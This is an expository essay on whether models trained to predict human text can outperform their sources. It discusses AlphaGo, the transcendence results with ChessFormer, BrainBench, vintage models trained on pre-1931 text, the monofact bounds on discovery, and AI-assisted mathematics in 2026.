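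People often report what happened, as the chemist did with her yield, so the contrast between what people say and what happens is too sharp. But the model can't choose the experiment. Suppose doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients. Case reports will then show more deaths with the drug than without it, even if it saves lives, and a perfect predictor of case reports will predict the same pattern in new ones. Someone who could assign the drug at random would soon discover that it works. A text-trained model can learn this only if somebody has run such a trial, or if the reports contain enough detail to adjust for how ill the patients were.

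A robotics experiment shows how feedback from failures can take a system beyond its demonstrators. Song, Mittal and Jain (2026), in *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate*, chose three tasks at which people steering a robot with virtual-reality controls succeeded in at most one attempt in ten. One was carrying a plate of loose tomatoes without spilling any. An AI coding agent wrote guardrails, code that holds back risky commands, and revised them after examining recordings of the attempts. In one round of a task that involved standing a marker on its end, the robot got the marker upright and then knocked it over as the gripper let go in nine out of ten attempts. The next version of the guardrails kept the gripper still while it opened and then withdrew it straight up.

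With the final guardrails, people succeeded in 70% to 90% of attempts. Robots trained to imitate these attempts succeeded in 60% to 70% when acting alone with the same guardrails. The robots did far better than people without guardrails, but no better than the assisted people they had copied. The improvement over unaided human skill came from the guardrails, which the coding agent had corrected based on earlier failures.

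### The evidence from Go

Silver's own work provides the best-known comparison of imitation with experience. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes AlphaGo, which began with a network trained to predict the moves of strong players on an internet server. The network trained on nearly 30 million positions and predicted the player's move 57% of the time, compared with about 44% for the best earlier programs. The researchers then had a copy of the network play against earlier versions of itself and reinforced the moves that led to wins. The resulting network beat the original in more than 80% of games.

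AlphaGo also searched through possible continuations before it moved. The search worked better when the network trained on human games suggested the moves than when the network trained with reinforcement learning did, even though the second network was the stronger player. The researchers thought this was because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one.

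AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and learned only by playing against itself (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, 2017). After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. For comparison, the researchers trained a network of the same design on human games. The human-trained network predicted professional players' moves about 54% of the time, against 49% for the self-trained network. Yet with the same kind of search, the self-trained player overtook the human-trained one within 24 hours of training.

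The comparison shows that a stronger network can play less like people, but this isn't always the case. A larger AlphaGo Zero network trained for 40 days was much stronger than the three-day one and also slightly better at predicting professional moves, getting about 51% right.

Human records contain more than their authors' skill. The self-trained network was worse at predicting the professionals' moves but slightly better at predicting who would win their games. Some of the knowledge that made AlphaGo Zero superhuman would therefore have helped a predictor that had to forecast results as well as moves. The human-trained network did learn to forecast results, but only from a fixed collection of games, while AlphaGo Zero could generate new games and find out who won.

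Search also accounts for much of AlphaGo Zero's strength. The final version had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Even after learning entirely from experience, the network was much weaker when it chose each move in a single step, as a language model chooses each token.

Go also suits this kind of learning unusually well. The rules fit on a page, a computer can play millions of games in days, and every game ends with a clear result. Most subjects people write about lack these advantages, since a medical trial takes years and a bad policy may never be clearly shown to have failed. Silver is betting that the approach will spread anyway, and has left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to build systems that learn from their own experience. Sutton thinks systems of this kind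 will eventually replace those that begin by imitating people, and his 2025 interview remains the fullest public account of that view.

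## How a model can outperform the people it learned from

AlphaGo Zero became superhuman by playing games and learning from who won. A model without such feedback can also outscore the people it learned from, because the argument that imitation stops at the human level applies only to sampling at a temperature of 1. The perfect predictor that got about 14 out of 20 yes-or-no questions right at that temperature gets all 20 right near zero.

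In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) worked out when a model does better than every expert who produced its training data. They call this "transcendence".

### Why a low temperature can help

Suppose there are k experts. Given an input x, such as a chess position, expert i chooses each possible output y with probability fᵢ(y|x), and a reward says how good that output is. R(f) is the average reward of someone who chooses according to f. Every expert responds to every kind of input and contributes equally to the training data. The model f̂ has the lowest possible loss on these data, and it transcends the experts if:

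R(f̂) > max R(fᵢ)

The model with the lowest loss reproduces the frequencies in its data, so f̂ is the average of the experts' probabilities. Its reward is then the average of their rewards:

R(f̂) = (1/k) × [R(f₁) + … + R(fₖ)]

An average can't be higher than the largest value in it, so plain sampling never produces transcendence in this setting, even with unlimited data and a network of any size.

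A low temperature can change this. As the temperature approaches zero, the model's reward approaches that of always making the experts' most common choice. If that reward is higher than the best expert's, the model beats the best expert at every temperature below some point. The proof therefore reduces the question to whether the most common choice is better than the best expert. (Zhang and colleagues use a slightly different formula for temperature from the usual one, but both have the same limit at zero.)

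Suppose that experts choose the right move 40% of the time and each of three wrong moves 20% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares these probabilities and rescales them, so the right move gets:

0.4² / (0.4² + 3 × 0.2²) ≈ 57%

Now suppose that the experts still choose the right move 40% of the time, but share a misconception that leads them to one particular wrong move 50% of the time. They choose each of the other two moves 5% of the time. The model then finds the right move this often:

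| Temperature | Scattered errors | One shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 39% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 29% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

The experts are equally good in both columns. Scattered errors split the opposition to the right move, while a shared error outvotes it.

The 40% in the first column could come from a single expert who knows the best move a fifth of the time and otherwise picks at random among all four, or from five specialists who each always find the best move in one kind of position and pick at random in the other four kinds. Zhang and colleagues prove that a low temperature leads to transcendence in both cases. A model trained on the single expert then plays as that person would without lapses, while a model trained on the specialists combines the knowledge of all five.

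Pooling can also correct people who are usually wrong. Suppose two experts each play the right move 40% of the time. The rest of the time, one makes mistake A and the other makes mistake B. At a low enough temperature, a model of either expert alone would always make that expert's mistake. Averaging the two experts gives 40% for the right move and 30% for each mistake, so a low enough temperature would always produce the right move.

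But the most common choice can also be worse than the best expert's. If 5% of authors understand a problem and the rest all make the same mistake, a model sampled near zero temperature will repeat that mistake every time, unless something in the prompt points to the better-informed authors. So I doubt that a low temperature helps much in frontier research, where a correct new idea starts out as a minority view.

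### From moves to sentences

*Language models can generate superior text compared to their input*, a forum post, applies the same idea to writing. It cites a 1906 fair where 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. The median guess was 1,207 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. The post argues that a language model's upper limit is therefore the crowd's combined judgment rather than that of its individual members.

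This works only if the errors are mostly noise, and a commenter asked why most of them couldn't come from shared bias instead. The post gives no evidence on how much of the error in human writing is noise and how much is shared bias, and the answer surely depends on the subject. Arithmetic slips, for example, vary more from writer to writer than popular misconceptions about history do.

A low temperature picks the most common answer rather than the median. The most common guess of an ox's weight could be a round number some distance from the true weight. To get the crowd's median from a model, someone would have to sample many guesses and take the middle one.

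Differences in wording cause a similar problem. Suppose 60% of people answer a question correctly, split evenly between three sentences that begin with different words, and the other 40% all give the same wrong sentence, which begins with another word. The wrong sentence's first word has a probability of 40%, and each of the other first words has 20%, so a model near zero temperature starts the wrong sentence and will probably finish it. Chess is a favourable case for the theorem because chess moves don't have synonyms.

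The typical answer isn't always what people want, either. In the discussion of the post, its author recalled a venture capital firm that refused to invest if all its partners were in favour. Another participant mentioned a blogger who tries to make each sentence as surprising as possible.

### ChessFormer

To test the theorem, Zhang and colleagues trained three transformers, called ChessFormer, to predict the moves in chess games. Each had 50 million parameters. The games came from a collection of about a billion that people played on the website Lichess between January and October 2023. One model saw only games between players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and the third up to 1500. The average player is rated about 1500, so the first two models learned from below-average players.

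The models read each game as a string of characters listing the moves and the result. They had no board, rules or information about ratings. The researchers measured each model's strength by having it play 100 games against each of three levels of the chess program Stockfish, which they estimated to have Lichess ratings of 1552, 1842 and 2142. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

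At a temperature of 0.001, the model with a cap of 1000 reached a rating of about 1450, and the model with a cap of 1300 reached about 1500. Under the usual Elo formula, a player rated 1450 takes about 93% of the points against one rated 1000. The researchers tried temperatures up to 1.5, and the models beat their caps only at low temperatures, as the theorem predicts. The model with a cap of 1500 played about as well as the players it had learned from.

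The researchers then used Stockfish to judge moves in 100 games that the model with the 1000 cap played against the weakest of the three opponents:

| Temperature | Average chance of winning | Chose Stockfish's best move | Chose one of its top three | Chose one of its top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 44.0% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 47.8% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 54.3% | 66.9% |

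The gain of about two percentage points is an average per move, and the model made about 38 moves in a game, so small gains could add up. In some positions the gain was more than five points. In one position, Black's rook was pinned in front of the queen, and only one move avoided losing a lot of material. As the temperature fell, the model settled on that move. Weak players often play sensibly until they blunder at an important moment, so removing scattered blunders can improve a game a great deal even if the other moves get no better.

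Chess doesn't quite fit the theorem, which assumes that every expert responds to every input. After about 15 moves, nearly every position is new, so there is no record of many players choosing a move in it. The model has to infer from similar positions what players would do. Its success shows that the effect can still occur when the model has to generalise in this way.

In a blog post also called *Transcendence*, Zhang and Malach (2024) say the idea came from Maia 1, an earlier network with a different design. Maia 1 learned only from players rated 1100 to 1200, but plays at around 1500.

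### Why the third model did not improve

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model with a cap of 1500 had too little diversity in its data. A player rated 1000 may be like a player rated 1500 who makes many random mistakes, so removing the mistakes leaves 1500-level play. Players rated 1500 differ from players rated 2000 in understanding, and they tend to have the same gaps in understanding as each other, so removing random mistakes wouldn't leave 2000-level play.

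They measured diversity by the entropy of the moves that people chose in a position, divided by its highest possible value:

diversity = −Σ f log₂ f / log₂ (number of legal moves)

Here f is the share of players who chose each move. In a position with 32 legal moves, the diversity is 0 if everyone plays the same move, 0.2 if players split evenly between two moves, and 1 if all 32 are equally common. The researchers sampled a million games for each cap and kept only positions with more than 100 recorded choices, which left roughly 3,000 positions per cap. Average diversity was highest for the cap of 1000 and lowest for the cap of 1500.

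This fits their explanation but is fairly weak support for it. There are only three data sets, and they differ in skill as well as diversity. The measure leaves out most of the middle game, where positions rarely repeat. High diversity also doesn't guarantee that errors cancel. If 28% of players choose a certain wrong move and 24% choose each of three other moves, one of which is right, the diversity is above 0.99, but a model near zero temperature always plays the wrong move.

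Another possibility is that a network of this size, trained this way, can't play much better than 1500 whatever games it sees, since all three models ended up near that rating. Maia 1 is some evidence against this, because it has a different design and reached about the same level from weak players' games. Training a much larger network on the same three sets of games would be a better test. If the larger version of the third model still stopped at 1500, the games would be the more likely cause.

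Language models also answered questions about Wikipedia articles more accurately at lower temperatures. This extends the temperature effect to text but doesn't demonstrate transcendence, because the test didn't compare the models with the people who wrote their training data.

ChessFormer beat the best players in its data, not just the average one, but it didn't need to find moves unknown to chess players to do so. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can devise solutions beyond those of a human expert.

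### Selecting the right expert

People write more about some things than others, but the proof that plain sampling can't lead to transcendence assumes that they write equally about everything. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) drop this assumption in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They call the cancelling of scattered errors "skill denoising", and add skill selection and skill generalization as two other ways for a model to outperform its sources.

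In skill selection, the model benefits from people writing mostly about what they know. With two experts a and b, plain sampling can beat both of them only if:

average of (rₐ − r_b) × (gₐ − g_b) > 0

For each question, rₐ and r_b are the experts' rewards, and gₐ and g_b are their shares of the text on that sort of question. On the whole, the better expert on a question must also write more about it.

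Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions and 10% of medical ones correctly, and a doctor does the reverse. On an exam with equal numbers of both, each scores 50%. If each writes 80% of the text in their own field and the other writes the rest, a model trained on that text and sampled at a temperature of 1 scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. If each writes only 40% of the text in their own field, the model scores 42%, worse than either of them. A low temperature would raise the 74% to 100%, but it would lower the 42% to zero if the wrong answers all express the same misconception.

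To test the three modes, Abreu and colleagues invented a world of about 25,000 people, places and other things, connected by 54,500 facts, such as that someone called Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss. They gave each simulated expert its own version of these facts, some of them false, had the experts write paragraphs, and fine-tuned GPT-2 on those paragraphs. Since the world was fictional, the model couldn't already know the answers. They then tested the model on completing sentences such as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is".

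In the denoising experiment, each expert knew the same share of the facts and made random errors about the rest. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, the model got more than 80% right at a temperature of zero. At a temperature of 1, it did about as well as a single expert. For each fact, about 20 of the 100 experts give the true answer, while the other 80 are scattered over many false ones, so the diversity that matters here is in the errors. With fewer experts, a false answer is more likely to be the most common by chance.

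In the selection experiment, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 areas of expertise and varied how strictly experts kept to what they knew. An expert who is right about a share s of an area writes down each of its facts with this probability:

p = α × s + (1 − α)

At α = 1, an expert who knows 90% of one area and 1% of another is 90 times as likely to write down a fact from the first area as from the second. At α = 0.8, p is 0.92 for the first area and 0.208 for the second, so the expert is only about four times as likely. Accuracy rose with α and with the number of experts. With enough experts who kept to their own areas, the model got nearly everything right, even though each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts.

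Here the experts had to know different things, and they had to write more about what they knew than about what they didn't. Real experts do this to some extent, but on the web popular subjects attract many confident people who are wrong, and the experiment doesn't show how often they outnumber the experts. Where selection works, a model can know far more than the best individual and nearly as much as all its sources combined. It can't go further, because at least one expert already knew each correct answer.

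### Combining what different experts know

Skill generalization concerns questions that no single expert can answer. Suppose one expert knows that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, and another knows that Morrathis Voidstrider governs Galadron Abyss. Neither expert alone can say who governs the place where Glimmerhold died, but a model that has learned both facts might be able to.

For this harder task, Abreu and colleagues used a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. They trained it on the experts' single facts and on up to 80,000 combined ones, each made of two facts from the same expert's area. They then tested it on combinations of facts from different experts' areas. The model knew nearly all the single facts but got only 34% of these questions right. Always giving the most common answer of the right type, such as the most frequently mentioned person, would score 20%.

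The score rose steadily as the model trained on more examples of combined facts. Rewording the paragraphs of single facts in several ways raised the score from 34% to 37%, while rewording the combined facts made no difference. The model scored over 60% when it learned to name the intermediate place before answering. Each step then requires only a fact that some expert knows, so the problem is again one of skill selection.

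The researchers argue that a model should learn to combine facts when this takes less storage than memorising the combinations. A model that memorises every combined fact needs an entry for each, while one that combines single facts needs an entry only for each single fact, plus a fixed amount of storage for the method of combining. If training favours the simpler solution, the model should learn to combine once the combined examples outnumber the single facts by more than that fixed amount. The experiment had 80,000 combined examples and about 54,500 single facts, yet the model still got two thirds of the new combinations wrong. The method of combining may take a lot of storage, or training may favour simplicity less than the researchers assume.

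With skill generalization, a model can answer questions that even the best individual can't. The answers still follow from what the sources know together, and the two experts could have found them by talking to each other. Abreu and colleagues leave out "skill discovery", the learning of abilities that none of the sources had.

### Predicting the results of neuroscience studies

In the invented world, some expert knew each of the facts involved. A harder test uses questions whose answers nobody had written down when the model trained. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) built such a test, BrainBench, in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*. They changed the results in abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023, for instance by reversing the direction of an effect, while keeping the text coherent. The test-taker sees both versions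 of an abstract and must pick the real one.

The researchers measured how well a model predicted the text of each version and counted the better-predicted one as its choice. BrainBench therefore measures the predictive ability that next-token training improves. Its results don't depend on the sampling temperature, because the models didn't have to write an answer.

On 200 pairs of abstracts, 15 language models averaged 81.4% accuracy, compared with 63.4% for 171 neuroscience experts. Guessing would give 50%, so the models beat chance by more than twice as much as the experts did. Among the fifth of answers for which the experts rated their own expertise highest, their accuracy rose to 66.2%. Models with 7 billion parameters did about as well as larger ones. Base models did better than the versions tuned for conversation, so reinforcement learning or instruction tuning can't explain the result.

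Luo and colleagues checked whether the models had memorised the abstracts. A model predicts memorised text much better than one would expect from how well an ordinary compression program shrinks that text. The models showed this pattern on the Gettysburg Address but not on the test abstracts. The models also did no better on studies from early 2023, which were more likely to have appeared as drafts in their training data.

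The models did much worse when they saw only the sentence with the result, so they were also using the background and methods. This doesn't show that they could have predicted the result before the study, because scientists write abstracts after they know what they found, and the opening sentences may contain hints of it. But the experts saw the same hints and made less use of them.

The models and the experts had difficulty with different cases. The correlation in case difficulty was only 0.15 between models and experts, compared with 0.75 between models. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on text in reverse order also excelled at BrainBench, which suggests that models find patterns in the literature without following an argument as a human reader would.

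If people and models make different mistakes, combining their judgments could help. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* studied such combinations on 100 further cases, in which GPT-4 had altered the abstracts. The researchers chose these cases because the models' lead over the experts was smaller there, though still clear.

BrainBench is good evidence that a predictor of human text can beat the average expert at judging new results. It is weaker evidence about the best expert, because each person judged too few cases for anyone to tell reliably who was best. In the set of 100 cases, for example, each person judged three.

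The test also compares a model that has read much of the literature with people who answered alone. If each expert independently had a 63.4% chance of being right on every case, a majority vote of eleven experts would be right about 82% of the time, roughly the models' score. Real experts share some misconceptions, so their majority vote would probably be right less often. Even so, a model can beat nearly every individual on this test while only matching the majority vote of a small group.

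In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) asked 119 experts, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to forecast the findings of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The experts' pooled forecasts had a correlation of 0.87 with the actual effects, compared with 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.07 for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 therefore matched the group without clearly beating it, though this was a single study and GPT-4's training went beyond next-token prediction.

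## Whether prediction can yield knowledge no author had

BrainBench came close to testing whether a model can find something nobody had written down, but the models only had to pick the real result from two versions of an abstract. Coming up with a new truth is harder because nobody supplies the options. It is also harder to prove, because someone has to show that the statement is true, that it wasn't in the training text, and that learning to predict text enabled the model to find it.

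### A physics test for a model from 1911

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, a theory of gravity, as Einstein did in 1915. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) take up his question in *Introducing talkie*. They build "vintage language models," trained only on text from before a chosen date.

A current model can't take this test because it was trained on many accounts of general relativity, and disguising the question doesn't solve the problem. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested whether a model with 20 billion parameters could tell which of two rival explanations was a reinterpretation of the evidence. One pair was Einstein's relativity and Lorentz's aether theory. With the real names in place, the model was right in 87% of 60 trials. With every name replaced, it was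 right in 48%, no better than guessing. But it still got the relativity pair right every time, because it could recognise the theory from the algebra.

An examiner would also have to decide what counts as a pass. In 1911, Einstein predicted that the sun's gravity bends starlight by about 0.83 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). General relativity gives about twice that. It also explains why Mercury's orbit turns 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts, which had puzzled astronomers for decades. A model that answered 0.83 could be repeating Einstein's paper, but one that derived both the larger figure and Mercury's 43 from the same equations, without adjusting anything to fit, would have found something no author knew in 1911.

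Hassabis's test is very demanding. In *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) sort discoveries in physics into new solutions, new laws and new mathematical frameworks. They call general relativity a new framework and list no AI discovery of that kind. They think AI lacks the ability to choose the right questions and principles. A model could fail Hassabis's test and still find a useful material or prove a theorem. An easier version would give the model Einstein's equations and ask for the solution Karl Schwarzschild found soon afterwards, which led to the idea of black holes.

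### The first vintage models

Levine and colleagues trained talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, using roughly a thirtieth of the computation that went into Chinchilla. They also trained a "modern twin" on web text, with the same design and amount of computation. The twin did better on average, but removing questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models performed similarly on basic language and number tasks.

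To test whether talkie could do something the people who wrote its training text couldn't, the researchers had it write programs in Python, a language that didn't exist until about 1990. The prompt included a few example programs, and the model had 100 attempts at each problem. It solved a few problems. In one, the example function shifted every letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write a function that reversed the shift. It copied the example and changed a plus sign to a minus sign. All its correct programs were single lines or small changes to the examples, so the prompt had supplied most of what it needed. Larger vintage models did better, but performance improved slowly with size.

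Levine and colleagues also measured how improbable the model rated nearly 5,000 descriptions of historical events. The improbability rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This confirms that talkie has less information about events after 1930 than about earlier ones, but it doesn't show whether talkie rates true accounts of later events as more likely than false ones. Researchers could test that as BrainBench does, by comparing the model's ratings of true and altered accounts of discoveries made after 1930.

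*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a smaller model with an earlier cutoff, 7.24 billion parameters and a training collection of 54 billion tokens. A third project, Machina Mirabilis, produced GPT-1900, which has 3.29 billion parameters. A related model, *GPT-1905*, was trained on about 40 billion tokens from before 1905. Its training data cover Lorentz's electron theory but not special relativity, so researchers could use it to test whether a model can make Einstein's earlier discovery.

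None of these models is a strong candidate. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues tested several of them on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren on which guessing gives about 25%:

| Model | Parameters | Text up to | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 1900 | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 27.9% |
| talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 35.6% |
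| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 2025 | 51.6% |

Modern wording slightly disadvantages the old models. On another test, about everyday situations, rewriting the questions in 1800s prose raised TypewriterLM's score from 36% to 40% and lowered Qwen3-4B's from 66% to 54%. But a model that can barely answer school science questions was unlikely to discover general relativity, so its failure to do so is almost no evidence of a cap.

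The training text is also a poor match for the test. Papers from the Royal Society make up 0.13% of TypewriterLM's text, though its books include some science. Both talkie and TypewriterLM learned mainly from English, while Einstein and many of the physicists he built on published in German. Text recognition errors also lower performance. Levine and colleagues found that, with the same amount of computation, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books achieved only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%.

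If a vintage model did pass, the first thing to rule out would be later text in its training data. When asked about 1936, an earlier version of talkie named Roosevelt as president and described his legislation. The 13-billion-parameter version reproduces some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, one about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals that library records date by the year the series began.

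They also asked the models about events on both sides of their cutoffs. Under lenient marking, the chat version of talkie showed some knowledge of 53% of the earlier events and 0.9% of the later ones. The low second figure doesn't rule out later text in the training data, because the model failed to recall nearly half of the earlier events and may also fail to recall later ones that the data covered. A 2,000-token encyclopedia article on relativity could be enough to spoil the test, and it would make up less than a hundred-millionth of talkie's training text.

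Training after the prediction stage adds two further problems. Levine and colleagues used modern Claude models to judge talkie's answers and to chat with it, and an earlier version spoke in numbered lists after this training. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* describes a planned series of steps for one version of GPT-1900 that ends with "discovery RL", a stage of reinforcement learning. If that version found a new law of physics, it would be unclear how much prediction had contributed.

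Levine and colleagues hoped to release a vintage model at the level of GPT-3 in the summer of 2026, but it doesn't appear to have come out by early October. They estimate that over a trillion tokens of historical text are available, enough to train a model like the original ChatGPT. The supply of text limits how far this experiment can scale, so a vintage model may never get close to the size of current systems.

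### Missing mass and monofacts

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) take another approach in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*. They ask how much of a model's output could be new and true, given the statistics of its training data. They start from Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala's 2024 theory of why language models hallucinate, or state falsehoods fluently.

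Suppose a collection has 1,000 documents that each state one fact, and 100 of those facts, called monofacts, occur only once. The monofact rate is then 10%. If you remove a document at random, there is a 10% chance that its fact appears nowhere else in the collection. By the same reasoning, the next document you find has roughly a 10% chance of stating a fact the collection lacks, and this probability is called the missing mass.

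Roughly speaking, a calibrated model's probabilities match how often things occur. If the missing mass is 10%, such a model should put about 10% of its output on statements it has never seen. Kalai and Vempala assumed that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Because there are vastly more false statements than true ones, nearly all of that 10% would then be hallucination, and discovery would be practically impossible for any learning method.

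The assumption is reasonable for something like a novel's publication date, which nobody can work out from other facts, but less so for chemistry, where some untested compounds are far more plausible than others. Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore divide statements into those in the training data, a frontier of plausible candidates, and a huge remainder of arbitrary statements, almost all false. Each candidate is true with probability between α and β.

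If γ is the average probability of truth among the frontier statements that a model produces, the expected ratio of discoveries to false statements on the frontier is:

discoveries / false statements = γ / (1 − γ)

With α = 0.2 and β = 0.5, this ratio is between 1:4 and 1:1. A model that stays close to what is already known gets a better ratio, but its findings are less surprising.

The monofact rate, μ, then limits how much the model can discover. Let ρ be the share of the model's unseen statements that fall outside the frontier. For a calibrated model and a large training set:

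α × (1 − ρ) × μ ≤ discoveries as a share of output ≤ β × μ

If the monofact rate is 10% and half the unseen statements are outside the frontier, the lower bound is 1% of output (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1) and the upper bound is 5% (0.5 × 0.1).

The full formulas have extra terms for calibration error and for the size of the training set. With only 10,000 documents and 95% confidence in each bound, the range widens to about 0.5% to 6.8%, even with perfect calibration. Poor calibration widens it further.

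The upper bound doesn't use ρ. If exactly a tenth of the model's output is unseen and half of that lies outside the frontier, frontier statements make up 5% of the output, and at most half of them are true. Discoveries are then between 1% and 2.5% of output, and there are between three and nine false statements for each discovery. Someone has to separate the discoveries from the false statements, so a model like this is much more useful in a field where statements are easy to check.

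The theory shows that accurate prediction and discovery are compatible, and that a model that never stated anything false would also lose most of its discoveries. It doesn't prove that text prediction leads to discovery, because it assumes that a frontier exists and that the model puts some of its output there. The values of α and β are hard to estimate in practice, as Uzunoglu and colleagues acknowledge, so nobody can currently use the bounds to predict how much a particular model will discover.

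### New materials and DNA edits

Uzunoglu and colleagues tested the link between monofacts and discovery by fine-tuning two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it. For the materials task, they trained on a November 2024 copy of the Materials Project, a public database, and tested on formulas that were new in the September 2025 copy. Both models' earlier training data ended before the September 2025 copy. The prompt lists the elements in a material, some of its properties, and the positions of its atoms without saying which atom is which. The model has 16 attempts to name the exact formula.

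The researchers varied how many training examples were monofacts, which in this task meant that no other example had the same combination of elements. The share of new materials that gpt-oss-20b identified was:

| Share of monofacts in training | With atom positions | Without atom positions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21.3% | 13.9% |
| 50% | 22.5% | 15.3% |
| 100% | 27.8% | 20.6% |

In the genomics task, the model receives a 200-letter DNA sequence and has to find a single edit that changes its activity in three kinds of human cells by specified amounts. The edit can be any of 600 one-letter substitutions or an insertion. The researchers trained each model on 20,000 examples and then on 4,000 more with written reasoning. Here a monofact was a sequence that didn't overlap with any other by more than 150 letters. Both models found more of the correct edits as the share of monofacts rose.

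The trend in the materials task disappeared when the models trained on the second set of examples three or five times instead of once. This fits the theory, because repetition made the models' calibration worse, most of all at high monofact rates. To check whether the benefit came simply from more varied data, Uzunoglu and colleagues kept the number of element combinations at 5,000 and the number of examples at 10,000, and monofacts still helped. But raising the monofact rate also concentrated the remaining examples in fewer combinations. With no monofacts, every combination had two examples, while at a rate of 40%, 4,000 combinations had one and the other 1,000 had six each. So some of the benefit could have come from training on some combinations more often.

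The newer materials aren't a clean test of the theory either, because the theory concerns data of the same kind as the training data, and these materials differ from it. On unseen materials from the same copy of the database as the training data, monofacts increased both discoveries and hallucinations, as predicted. On the newer materials, nearly everything the models produced was unseen at every monofact rate, and a higher rate shifted output from false formulas to correct ones.

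These are discoveries in a limited sense, because the properties and atom positions in each prompt describe a material already in the database, and the model fills in a missing part. A formula new to the database could also have appeared in an earlier paper. The best evidence against simple recall is that changing only which examples a model learned to predict changed how many unseen formulas it found. Both models had already been instruction-tuned, but that was the same at every monofact rate. So learning to predict recorded materials can help a model name unrecorded ones, though far less reliably than a laboratory would need.

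### The claim of a fixed horizon

Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua take the opposite view and argue that no language model of the present kind can get past a fixed limit. In *The Novelty Horizon, H_N* (2026), they place a task beyond a model's reach if it meets any of three conditions:

- it lies outside the convex hull of the training data, the region you can reach by averaging training examples
- it requires causal reasoning that the correlations in the data don't contain
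- it depends on information from after the training data ends

They say that larger models, more data and better prompts can't overcome this, and that new designs are necessary.

Their evidence comes from a short circuit with diodes that limit the voltage. They asked a model of the GPT-5.2 class to write a program that generates realistic measurements, first from a few basic figures and then with the full experimental procedure. The first program calculated the electrical quantities from one another, so Ohm's law held to within 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms. In the real measurements, independent noise in the voltage and the current produced discrepancies of about 0.006 ohms. The second program produced extreme outliers and kept every voltage below 0.3 volts, missing the range where the diodes matter. Asking the model directly for numbers also failed.

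This shows that one model simulated one circuit badly, and that invented data can look plausible while breaking the rules of real measurement, but it doesn't show a limit on discovery. The physics the model got wrong is in textbooks, since Kimuya and colleagues derive their own law by adding the standard diode equation to Ohm's law. A programmer could fix the first fault by adding separate random noise to the voltage and the current. The study also didn't compare the model with people who had to write such a program without measuring the circuit, and they might make similar mistakes.

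The first condition is too strict to be useful. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) point out in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that when each example has many independent features, new data almost never fall inside the convex hull of the old data. For points spread evenly through a ball in 100 dimensions, a new point is likely to fall inside the hull only after roughly ten trillion examples. By this standard, models extrapolate all the time, even when answering ordinary questions.

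Results that came after a model's training data ended are evidence against the third condition, at least in its broad form. Models outscored the experts on BrainBench, and gpt-oss-20b named over a quarter of the new materials. Kimuya and colleagues could reply that this performance isn't reliable enough, or that those tasks were within the horizon. But if every success counts as evidence that the task was within the horizon, no experiment can refute the claim, so they would have to say in advance which discoveries a model can't make.

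Some knowledge requires measurement. A model can't learn the noise in a particular sensor on a particular day from reading, and a person can't know it without measuring it either.

### New mathematics in 2026

Claims of discovery are easier to test in mathematics, because a proof can settle whether a statement is true without laboratory work. In 2026, AI systems contributed to several results that would be new to everyone.

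In July, Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, found with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. According to the conjecture, a function made of polynomials has a polynomial inverse whenever its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant. An explicit counterexample is easy to check, however the model came up with it. You calculate the determinant and confirm that the function sends two different points to the same place, which is impossible if it has an inverse.

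OpenAI announced in May that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. Uzunoglu and colleagues describe the result as externally verified, which makes it stronger evidence than the company's announcement alone.

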